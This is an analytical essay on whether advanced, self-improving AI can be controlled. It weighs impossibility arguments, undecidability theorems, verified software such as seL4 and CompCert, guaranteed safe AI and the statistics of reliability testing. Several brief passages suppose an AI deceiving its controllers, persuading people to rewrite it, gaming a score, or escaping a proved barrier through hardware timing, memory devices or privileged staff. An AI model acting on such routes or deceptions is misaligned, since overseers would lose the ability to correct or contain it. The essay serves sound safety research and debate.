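# Whether complex, self-optimising systems can be controlled: the evidence on perfect design, foresight and containment

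## What does the claim say, and what would count as control?

Engineers, safety scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers all ask whether people can keep complex, self-optimising systems within limits. These machines have many interacting parts and alter their own workings as they run. Some writers on AI argue that people cannot safely control a self-improving system, because doing so would take a faultless design, complete foresight or unbreakable containment, and people have achieved none of these even for simpler machines. But people also say that aircraft and nuclear reactors are under control, though none of them is faultless, so part of the dispute is about what "control" means.

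### Basic terms

In engineering, *control* means keeping a system's behaviour within stated limits despite disturbances. A household thermostat does this by repeatedly measuring the room's temperature, comparing it with the setting, and switching the heating on or off. This is *feedback control*, which corrects the output continually instead of planning every action in advance. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns the heating on without needing to predict the weather or what the occupants will do.

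A power grid is a *complex system* because it has many interacting parts and nobody can predict its overall behaviour by studying each part separately. An engineer who understands every generator and line may still misjudge what happens when one line fails, because its load shifts at once to neighbouring lines and may overload them too. Engineers call such links *tight coupling*, meaning that a disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

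A *self-optimising system* adjusts its own settings while running to improve some measure of performance. An example is a thermostat that learns when the household gets up and starts the boiler earlier to suit. A *self-modifying system* can also change its own program or design. The thermostat would be self-modifying if its software could rewrite the routine that reads the sensor, or the rule for what counts as warm enough. An engineer who had inspected the program could not then vouch for later versions of it.

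### The claim and its authors

Yampolskiy (2022), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the most general version of the claim in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence (a system smarter than any person) that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. He accepts that people can make AI safer, but holds that anything short of 100 per cent safety is not enough where human extinction is at stake. He thinks that none of the many possible designs is safe, not just that designers may fail to find a safe one.

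In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he likened the permanent control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. He argued that it would require writing the most complex program in history, getting it right first time, and keeping it free of bugs for a century or longer. He granted that people "can definitely keep up for a while", but denied that they can do so indefinitely.

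*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models together to split the reasoning of the podcast's guests, including this argument, into separate premises, some of which the guests never voiced. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196. The argument's explicit premises include that AI systems will go on improving and eventually modify themselves, that *formal verification* can approach certainty but never reach it, and that a self-modifying system can store pieces of its code outside itself, where no guarantee covers them. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its *specification*, the written statement of what it must and must not do. The models also supplied an unstated premise, that nobody has ever built a complex piece of software and kept it free of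 bugs indefinitely, and much of the argument depends on it.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, compare AI with other engineering problems. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their comparisons. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. In a nuclear reactor, a self-amplifying reaction can accelerate faster than the operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent opponent who searches for unusual cases the designers missed, and with a superintelligence that opponent might be the system itself. Control is also difficult because engineers do not write a large language model line by line. They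 run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers what behaviour they encode.

They limit their conclusion to the present, calling the challenge "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that they do not think it impossible to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. They believe people would manage it with enough trial and error, but fear that the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. Their comparisons with spacecraft and nuclear reactors can also be used to argue that control does not require perfect design, since spacecraft have landed on Mars and reactors have run for decades with designs that nobody would call perfect. Adler points out that the spacecraft engineers had precise methods of navigation, and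 that the reactor engineers knew the rate of neutron multiplication above which the reaction grows out of control. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI.

### Three demands and an escalation

Put together, these arguments ask three things of anyone who would control an advanced AI.

One demand is perfect design. Yampolskiy quotes an engineering author who says that nothing made by humans has ever been shown to be incapable of failing, and another passage according to which a single bug would void any guarantee of safety. The second demand is foresight. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take, even for someone who knows its final goals, though he allows that statistical forecasts may still be better than guessing. The third demand is containment, a barrier meant to keep a dangerous thing, or its effects, inside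 a defined boundary. He reports a consensus among researchers that nobody could confine a powerful AI permanently, and cites a theorem to the same effect that covers arbitrary programs.

Self-improvement makes perfect design, foresight and containment all harder to achieve. The design has to stay faultless through every later version, the forecast has to cover programs that do not exist yet, and the barrier has to hold against a system more capable than the one it was built to contain. Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt add in the magazine *Nautilus* that a superintelligence could get round its original programming by rewriting itself or by persuading people to rewrite it.

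Perfect design, foresight and containment may not be the only ways to control a system. A thermostat has none of them. Its parts wear out, it cannot predict temperature changes, and no barrier surrounds it, but it keeps a room at 20 degrees by correcting errors after they appear. The argument that AI cannot be controlled therefore has to show that this kind of correction would not work for AI. It might not, because an AI, unlike a cold room, might deceive whoever is controlling it, and its errors might do lasting harm before they are corrected. But neither of these problems follows from the fact that design, foresight and containment are imperfect.

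### What would count as control?

Yampolskiy's definition of control is stricter than an engineer's. He says people have complete control of an intelligent system only if they can set all its relevant features and keep the final say over what it does. He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has judged that a workout would do some good. He argues that none of the four offers both full control and full safety.

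His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also broken an order. The logic is sound, but it only rules out a machine that carries out every order anyone can phrase, which is less than he needs to show. The paradox doesn't arise for a brake pedal, which accepts only one command. A similar problem affects the definition of controllability he borrows from control theory, the ability to steer a system into any state it could occupy. A house with one thermostat and one boiler fails that test because nobody can heat the bedroom to 16 degrees and the kitchen to 22, even though the temperature stays within limits.

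Suppose control means that the system stays within stated limits. Whether the claim holds then depends on how reliably the system must do so, and there are at least three possible standards for that.

**Perfect control** allows no departure from the limits under any circumstances. By this standard the claim is true, but it is also true of simple systems such as thermostats. Even Yampolskiy's example of an AI that is "in every sense fully controllable", a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, falls short, because it runs on a chip and chips fail. A computer can check the program's move in every arrangement of the board, since nine squares that are each empty or hold one of two marks give at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, but this check doesn't rule out a hardware fault. A passage Yampolskiy quotes elsewhere in the paper gives a short circuit as one way for a fault to enter a finished design.

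The tic-tac-toe program does meet a weaker standard, **control proved for stated conditions**. If the hardware works and the rules of the game stay as they are, the program will never make an illegal move. By this standard, the claim is plainly false for simple programs and unsettled for advanced AI, where the answer depends on whether anyone can write down the limits and the conditions. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can, because designers can work through a narrow system's finite set of choices, while a general system can act in any domain and may err in all of them. This objection is serious, but it is stronger against an attempt to prove everything about such a system than against an attempt to prove one thing, such as that it cannot send data over a particular cable.

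The third standard is **control to a stated failure rate**, which allows the system to leave its limits, but no more often than an agreed rate. A 99 per cent chance of a century without failure requires a yearly failure probability of about one in 10,000. Yudkowsky applied this standard in an older passage that Yampolskiy reproduces. He wrote that a proof that stable goals are impossible would have to show that an AI cannot modify itself over many rounds with "bounded low cumulative failure probability".

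The word "cumulative" matters because imperfect safeguards make eventual failure certain only if the risk per change falls too slowly or not at all. Suppose every change that a system makes to itself has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of breaking its safeguards. After 1,000 changes, the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the changes continue. If each change instead carries half the risk of the one before, the total chance can never exceed 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + … = 0.002, however many changes follow. Halving the risk every time would be hard, and Yampolskiy quotes authors who expect errors to multiply as a system grows more complex. But evidence can bear on how fast the risk falls or rises.

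Yampolskiy rejects the third standard for AI. Where extinction is possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety", and in *Nautilus* he and Hunt call merely probabilistic confidence unacceptable at such stakes. One can share the worry and still reject the conclusion, because higher stakes call for a lower failure rate, perhaps far lower than any engineer has ever demonstrated, but not necessarily zero. Adler calls even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of everyone's death an outlandish risk to tolerate. Most people would agree, but a lower figure could still be tolerable. Yampolskiy also ends his paper by urging more safety research, arguing that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which would be hard to explain if partial safety were worth nothing.

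The choice of standard also confuses the public argument. Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who thinks the risks are overstated. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether failures will be recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures following breakthroughs applies to irreversible harms. These are real disagreements, but LeCun's conclusion that the risks are "manageable" is compatible with one of Yampolskiy's conclusions, that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

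### From "never achieved" to "not achievable"

The remaining premise, which the language models had to supply, is that no complex program has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. If that is true, does it follow that none could?

Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would violate the conservation of energy, a law that also explains why inventors have failed to build one. The comparison with perpetual motion therefore shows that control is impossible only if a similar law rules it out, since a record of buggy software isn't enough. Yampolskiy believes that he has several such laws, in the form of impossibility theorems from mathematics and computer science, and the claim in its absolute form depends on them.

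On its own, the record of failures is weaker evidence than it appears, because its weight depends on how hard people were trying to succeed. Yampolskiy notes that most software is released without any attempt at formal verification, so its bugs mostly show what happens when nobody aims for perfection. He also quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they yield a proof of impossibility.

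The best-known warning against this inference comes from Yudkowsky, and Yampolskiy gives it at length. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone has thought of or ever will. People once called heavier-than-air flight, useful energy from the nucleus and travel to the Moon impossible. As he put it, "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." His later pessimism does not contradict this, because in another passage from the same year he distinguished two meanings of "impossible", a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that", and said he had only ever used the word in the second sense. The 2025 book also uses it in that sense, whereas Yampolskiy is trying to show impossibility in the first.

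Track records are useful evidence for forecasts. Earlier teams' results give reason to doubt that the next team will get a very complex program right at the first attempt. The warning therefore weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's narrower claim, about present knowledge and skill, less than it weakens the universal one.

It is also unclear what a counterexample would look like. Yampolskiy has proposed a "Fundamental Thesis of Security", under which every security system will eventually fail and anyone whose system has not failed should "just wait longer". No length of safe operation could count against that. He says that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is at least theoretically possible could definitively disprove his findings, but he also holds that confidence in mathematical proofs can only be probabilistic. Under the perfect standard, then, the claim cannot be refuted, so it gives little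 guidance about any particular machine.

### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy answers the counterexample warning by saying that the other side has yet to produce a counterexample. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not in a class of unsolvable problems before they spend resources on it, and that nobody has done this for the control of AI. The burden of proof therefore lies with those who say that control is possible, and ideally they would meet it by showing how to control AI.

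Yampolskiy's complaint about unsupported optimism is fair. Several of the optimists he quotes offer only opinions and personal probabilities, and Tobias Baumann puts successful alignment at 80 to 90 per cent on fairly general grounds. But the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible, and the claim that "no such design is possible" needs support as much as its opposite does. Early in the same paper, Yampolskiy says that the status of the problem is not known with any degree of confidence, and it would remain unknown if his arguments for impossibility failed.

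In *Nautilus*, Yampolskiy and Hunt use "burden of proof" in a different sense. They invoke the precautionary principle, the rule that whoever introduces a new technology should show it to be safe before releasing it, and apply it to AI companies. This rule concerns who may impose a risk on whom, and it does not depend on the impossibility claim. A regulator can refuse to license a reactor whose builder has not shown it to be safe, without supposing that nobody could build a safe one.

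## Can a complex design be proved free of faults?

The absolute form of Yampolskiy's argument rests on theorems about what one program can determine about another. The theorems are sound, and the oldest is ninety years old. But they concern a checker that must work for every possible program, while an engineer usually wants to check one program and can choose how to write it. Some teams have proved thousands of lines of real software correct. Other people later found faults in verified software, and these show fairly precisely what a proof doesn't cover.

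### What the theorems rule out

Some programs eventually stop, and others run for ever. The *halting problem* is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this in every case. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. One could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

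In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. Under *Rice's theorem*, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. For example, no test can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length.

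Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to dangerous AI. Their proof has four steps.

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, with T sealed off from the outside world so that it cannot hurt anyone. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, runs a routine that does hurt people.
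3. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Give HaltHarm to Harm. The verdict reveals whether T halts on I, and this works for any T and I. Since no program can solve the halting problem, Harm cannot exist.

For example, suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Harm would have to settle that question to determine whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous.

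In the last part of the argument, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. A perfect guard would stop the machine if it was going to do harm and otherwise let it act. The guard would need Harm to tell these cases apart, so it is impossible.

The proof depends on the words "in every other case", which mean that the guard may never raise a false alarm. If false alarms were allowed, a guard could reject any program that contains the harmful routine without checking whether T halts. It would block some harmless programs, but it would also block HaltHarm. More generally, a checker can reject every program that lacks a proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly conclude that even in the best case some small rate of error must remain, but the theorem allows all the errors to be refusals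 of harmless programs.

They also use the *busy beaver* puzzle to show how quickly such questions become hard. The task is to find which machine with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before it stops. No procedure can do this for every number of states. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had determined whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 a group of online volunteers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. A problem with no general solution can therefore still be solved in particular cases, but the difficulty rises steeply, and one six-state machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because the search for busy beavers involves the programs of a given size that are hardest to analyse,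 whereas an engineer can look for one that is easy to understand.

The paper's more serious objection is about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. Formal verification works for restricted programs with restricted inputs, such as train scheduling. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or poverty would take the state of the world as its input, and Alfonseca and colleagues think no available technique could handle that. They grant that people run billions of unverified programs every day and are confident, for practical purposes, that opening an app will not launch missiles. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

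### Building a program so that it can be proved

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorems but stress that they concern arbitrary programs. They would start with a few parts and operations that already have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of training a system and then checking whether it is safe. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof that it has the property.

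Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. A simple neural network applies a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other short calculations to its input, so it always finishes. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all and use a *judge function*, which returns yes or no, to check whether each output is acceptable. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is rarely practical. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible images. Melo and colleagues mention 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit, but that is also optimistic, because one computer running a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years.

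They prefer a filter. The judge function checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless default. For example, if a network is supposed to give the probability that a picture shows a cat, a final step can force the number to lie between 0 and 1, however the network was trained. The guarantee holds for any model that halts, even if nobody understands the model. But it is only as good as the judge, and they say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

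The guarantee of halting can also fail when the model runs in a loop. An AI agent calls its model repeatedly until some condition is met, so the series of calls may never end even though each call does. A counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, this does not make the agent safe, because a program can do damage before it stops. A judge that looks at one output at a time may also approve every step of a harmful plan.

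Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint, replies to them by name. He concedes that exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system. But he objects that a general AI needs a guarantee across every finite configuration it might come to occupy, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. He also has a separate theorem about systems that rewrite themselves. He adds that even a finite search may be impossible in practice. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions and a correct move in each, but no computer could go through them all.

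Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no verifier for such systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once, meaning that it never passes an unsafe system, passes every safe one, and finishes in a reasonable time. This is plausible as mathematics, but an engineer can give up completeness, as the guard that refuses unproved programs does. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that any system general enough to be useful will be among those refused, since he defines general intelligence partly by the ability to compute anything computable. Ordinary computers already have that ability, apart from the limits of their memory, and people have still proved important things about them by proving facts about the software that stands between a program and the rest of the machine.

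### A kernel with a proof

An operating-system *kernel* controls other programs' access to the processor, memory and attached devices. A bug in the kernel may let a malicious program read another program's data or take over the machine. The most thoroughly proved kernel is seL4, which a research group in Sydney first verified in 2009. It is a *microkernel*, meaning that its designers included only the functions that had to be in the kernel.

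The proof holds whatever the programs running on top of seL4 do, even if they attack it. It does not depend on predicting their behaviour, so the halting problem is not an obstacle. The guarantee covers only access, however, so a program with permission to send email can still send a fraudulent one.

The team wrote three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each service should do, a more detailed version that a computer could execute, and the working C code. They then proved that the C code can do only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version can do only what the abstract specification allows. The C code therefore never departs from the specification. The kernel also cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or fall to attacks in which a program sends it malformed data, provided that the assumptions hold. Most of the work went into proving more than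 150 *invariants*, facts about the kernel's data that must stay true through every operation. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that the binary code matches the C and that the kernel enforces its rules on access.

*Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel, reports that at first completion the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, a low-level language for instructing the processor directly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was itself 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line of verified code. By 2015, new features and further proofs had brought the total to some 500,000 lines of proof.

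This work took about 22 person-years, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). About 20 of those went into the proof, nearly half of that on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, gives a lower figure of 12 person-years, or $350 a line, but still considers it too much for most systems. Kit, the first kernel whose code anyone verified directly, had about 300 lines of machine language, so there has been progress from a very low start.

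Student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification and similar mistakes, but many of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which the proofs still depend. The assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The hardware must work as its model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel, which is known to be false. In particular, the model leaves out timing, so a program might pass on a secret by varying how long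 it takes to do something. The page also notes that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work to narrow some of these gaps, including timing and processors with several cores.

So seL4 fails Yampolskiy's standard of perfection but meets the standard of control proved for stated conditions. It is unclear how far this success can extend to larger systems. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need a hundred times the work, or about 1,200 person-years if seL4 took 12. Splitting it into ten separate modules of seL4's size would reduce the total to 120 person-years, since each module would take 12. The new operating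 system follows this strategy, using small modules with narrow connections between them and relying on seL4 to keep them apart.

Proving a design one part at a time works only if the parts are separate. In a power grid, a proof that treats each line on its own would miss a cascade of overloads. Microkernels also make the task look smaller than it is, because they move work outside the kernel. According to the 2026 survey, complicated jobs such as memory management take place outside the seL4 kernel, and the proof does not cover them.

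### Where verified software still goes wrong

A *compiler* translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and a fault in it can make a correct program run incorrectly without anyone noticing. Csmith is a tool that tests compilers by writing random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the outputs of the compiled programs. If one output differs from the rest, it is probably wrong. Over three years, Csmith's developers found bugs in every compiler they tried and reported 325 of them to 11 development teams. Of the 79 bugs in GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, the maintainers gave 25 the highest priority, which blocks a release.

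One of the eleven was CompCert, a compiler whose central stages come with a machine-checked proof that they preserve the meaning of the program. It also had bugs. In one case, it compiled a test of whether minus one is less than or equal to a quantity that is always 0 or 1. The answer is always yes, but the compiled code returned no. This fault and five similar ones were in a part the proof did not cover, the front end, which reads the programmer's text. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

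In CompCert, the testers found none of the errors they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler, which rearrange the program to run faster. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong translations with Csmith. CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to some of the code where the bugs had been. These results are good evidence that the proof worked as intended, since testing with the same tool and the same sort of program kept revealing faults in the unproved compilers.

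Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found similar problems in software that runs on several computers and has to keep them in agreement. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some gave users wrong results, and some invalidated the proof. The researchers traced the bugs to false assumptions that the verified parts relied on.

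MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, groups the causes of faults in verified systems. The verified code relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages, people can misuse the proof tools, and the specification may require too little or too much. Suppose a customer's computer sends a payment order, gets no reply and sends it again. If the specification does not require the server to carry out each order at most once, a server that pays twice can still be proved correct.

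Assumptions can also become false after they have been checked. In his 1991 Turing Award lecture, *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, Corbató described a mishap on an early shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The text editor kept its work in a temporary file, on the assumption that only one person at a time would be editing in any directory. The system's programmers later asked for an exception so that several of them could work in the system directory at once, and nobody remembered the editor's assumption. One afternoon, everyone who logged in saw the complete list of users' passwords instead of the message of the day. The editor still worked as intended, and a proof of its correctness would still have been valid, but the proof would have depended on an assumption that was no longer true.

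Corbató concluded that the designers of ambitious systems should expect something to go wrong and ask when, and that neither testing nor proof always works. The record of verified software partly supports him, but it also shows that proof narrows the places where faults can remain. The bugs in CompCert and the three distributed systems lay in the specification, the assumptions about hardware and other software, the use of the tools, or code that nobody had tried to prove. Someone who checks seL4 can concentrate on a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of C.

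A proof of the kernel takes away the easier routes an advanced AI could use to escape control, but it doesn't help much against the others. An AI that wanted to get past a proved barrier would have no reason to attack the proved part. It would try to exploit the processor's timing, the devices attached to the memory or the person with permission to change the settings.

### Why "does no harm" is hard to specify

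The abstract specification of the seL4 kernel took about four person-months to write. A kernel offers a limited set of services, and its designers could say exactly what each should do. A mistake in the specification would still have been carried into the proved kernel, because a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, not that the specification is what people wanted.

"Does no harm" is much harder to write down. Whether an answer is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, so it cannot be judged from the program's output alone. The same answer about a solvent could help a chemist or a poisoner. People also disagree about which harms are acceptable, for example when a medicine cures thousands but injures a few. Melo and colleagues mention arguments that human values contain contradictions, in which case there might be no computable function that captures them.

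Designers therefore tend to specify something they can measure and hope that it stays close to what they want. An AI that earns points in a game may find a trick that raises its score without finishing the game, even though its designers wanted it to finish. Alfonseca and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to maximise happiness destroys all life and runs fast simulations of happy thoughts. They close with a comparison that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, drew between learning machines and W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw. In the story, a father wishes on the paw for 200 pounds. His son is then killed by machinery at work, and the employer pays the family exactly the sum the father had asked for.

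Harm has to be defined before the halting problem becomes relevant. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone has already written perfectly reliable rules against harm in a precise programming language, and their proof represents harm as a single labelled routine, which real programs do not have. Even if the halting problem were solved, nobody would know what to check for in an AI that gives medical advice.

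Narrower limits are easier to state. A designer can require that a program contact only certain addresses, never order more than a certain dose, or never spend money without a second signature. Designers can realistically prove that a suitably built system obeys each of these limits, and each limit rules out one way of doing harm. But someone still has to anticipate each kind of harm, and the proof gives no protection against those the limits don't cover.

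### Neural networks and "guaranteed safe AI"

Neural networks add another difficulty because they have no intended invariants for a proof to build on. The invariants in the seL4 proof were facts that the programmers had relied on, at least roughly, when they wrote the code, but no programmer chose the individual numbers in a trained network for a reason.

People can prove mostly local claims about networks. For a given picture, a verifier may show that changing each pixel by less than a set amount would not alter the label. Melo and colleagues point to a method that divides the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly, which is far quicker than trying every input. But a proof about one picture does not carry over to the next, and it does not show that the label was right. For a language model, even the local claim is hard to define. Adding the word "not" to a request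 can reverse its meaning, so there is no obvious distance within which the answer should stay the same. Nobody has proved a claim as broad as "never helps a poisoner" about a large language model.

In 2024 a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a way round this, called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that, if the world model is correct, the AI meets the specification or at least has a bounded probability of failing to. Nobody needs to understand the network itself. It could propose a plan or a program together with a proof, and a small, trusted checker would reject anything unproved. Because the checker may reject safe proposals as well as unsafe ones, neither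 the halting problem nor Rice's theorem rules it out.

The proposal's obvious weakness is its world model, which serves the same purpose as the hardware model in seL4's proof. Engineers design processors to match a published description, yet seL4's hardware model still leaves out timing. The human immune system and the bond market are harder to model because nobody designed them to match a description. A bound on the chance of failure within a model is of little use if the model has a much larger chance of being wrong. Gumbau Mezquita argues more generally that schemes in which code comes with its own proof, and shields and boxes for AI, must each sacrifice the generality of the system, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee.

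That seems right, but the sacrifice may be worth making. An AI that runs the pumps of a water network does not need to be general, and engineers have good models of pipes. Guaranteed safe AI looks feasible for such systems, but remote for an assistant that talks to millions of people on any subject. Its supporters need to show that narrow systems can do enough useful work for people to do without general ones, which is at least partly an economic question.

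Somebody also has to write the proofs. Language models can now write them in the formal languages that proof checkers read, and a bad proof does little damage because the checker rejects it. On the seL4 figures, if a machine had done all of the proving, people would have spent about two and a half person-years on the specification, design and code, instead of 22 on the whole project. The true saving would be smaller, because the people who did the proving also learned where the design was wrong. The first stage of the proof led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them because of bugs in the design or its algorithms.

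The seL4 costs date from before language models could do this work, so they show where savings could fall but can't measure any savings so far. Older automatic provers, which search for a proof without human guidance, have already replaced some of the labour, but *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* reports that they can handle only code of very limited complexity and work best on small, simple modules. With either sort of tool, someone still has to decide what to prove and check that the hardware and neighbouring software behave as the proof assumes, which is where the verified systems went wrong.

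Proofs that take little work would be most valuable when a design keeps changing. A system that rewrote itself every day would have to be proved correct again each day. One late change to seL4 affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort.

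## Can rare failures be foreseen from tests and risk analysis?

Most systems have not been proved correct, and even the seL4 proof relies on unproved assumptions about the hardware. Engineers therefore also run a system and count how often it fails. This works well for common failures, but dangerous failures are usually rare, and the rarer a failure is, the longer a test must run before its absence is good evidence that the risk is low. For the rarest failures, engineers instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, which requires further assumptions.

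### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 per cent when λt equals ln 20, or about 3. If the rate were higher than about 3/t, a run of t hours without failure would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Engineers therefore say that such a run shows, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate no higher than about 3/t. For example, 3,000 hours without failure support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours.

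Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence measures how severely the test would have challenged an unreliable machine. The chance that the machine is reliable also depends on how likely that was before the test, so 95 per cent confidence does not mean a 95 per cent chance that it is reliable.

Aviation standards call for a catastrophic failure rate of no more than one in a billion hours for each function of an aircraft's electronics. By the 3/t rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running day and night would need 340 years. If one of them failed during the test, the total testing time needed would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

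In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA did a similar calculation for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to wait an average of 1.14 million years just to see the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

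Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A fault causes a failure only when an input triggers it, and inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so failures look random from outside.

Butler and Finelli also examined apparent short cuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes in all. But the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years on average, at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

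Faster testing helps only some systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, 16 months of testing covers more than a million years of use. A flight-control computer already handles at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing it can't go much faster. Running several separately written versions and taking a vote doesn't remove the need for long tests either, because someone has to show that the versions rarely fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would probably not reveal it.

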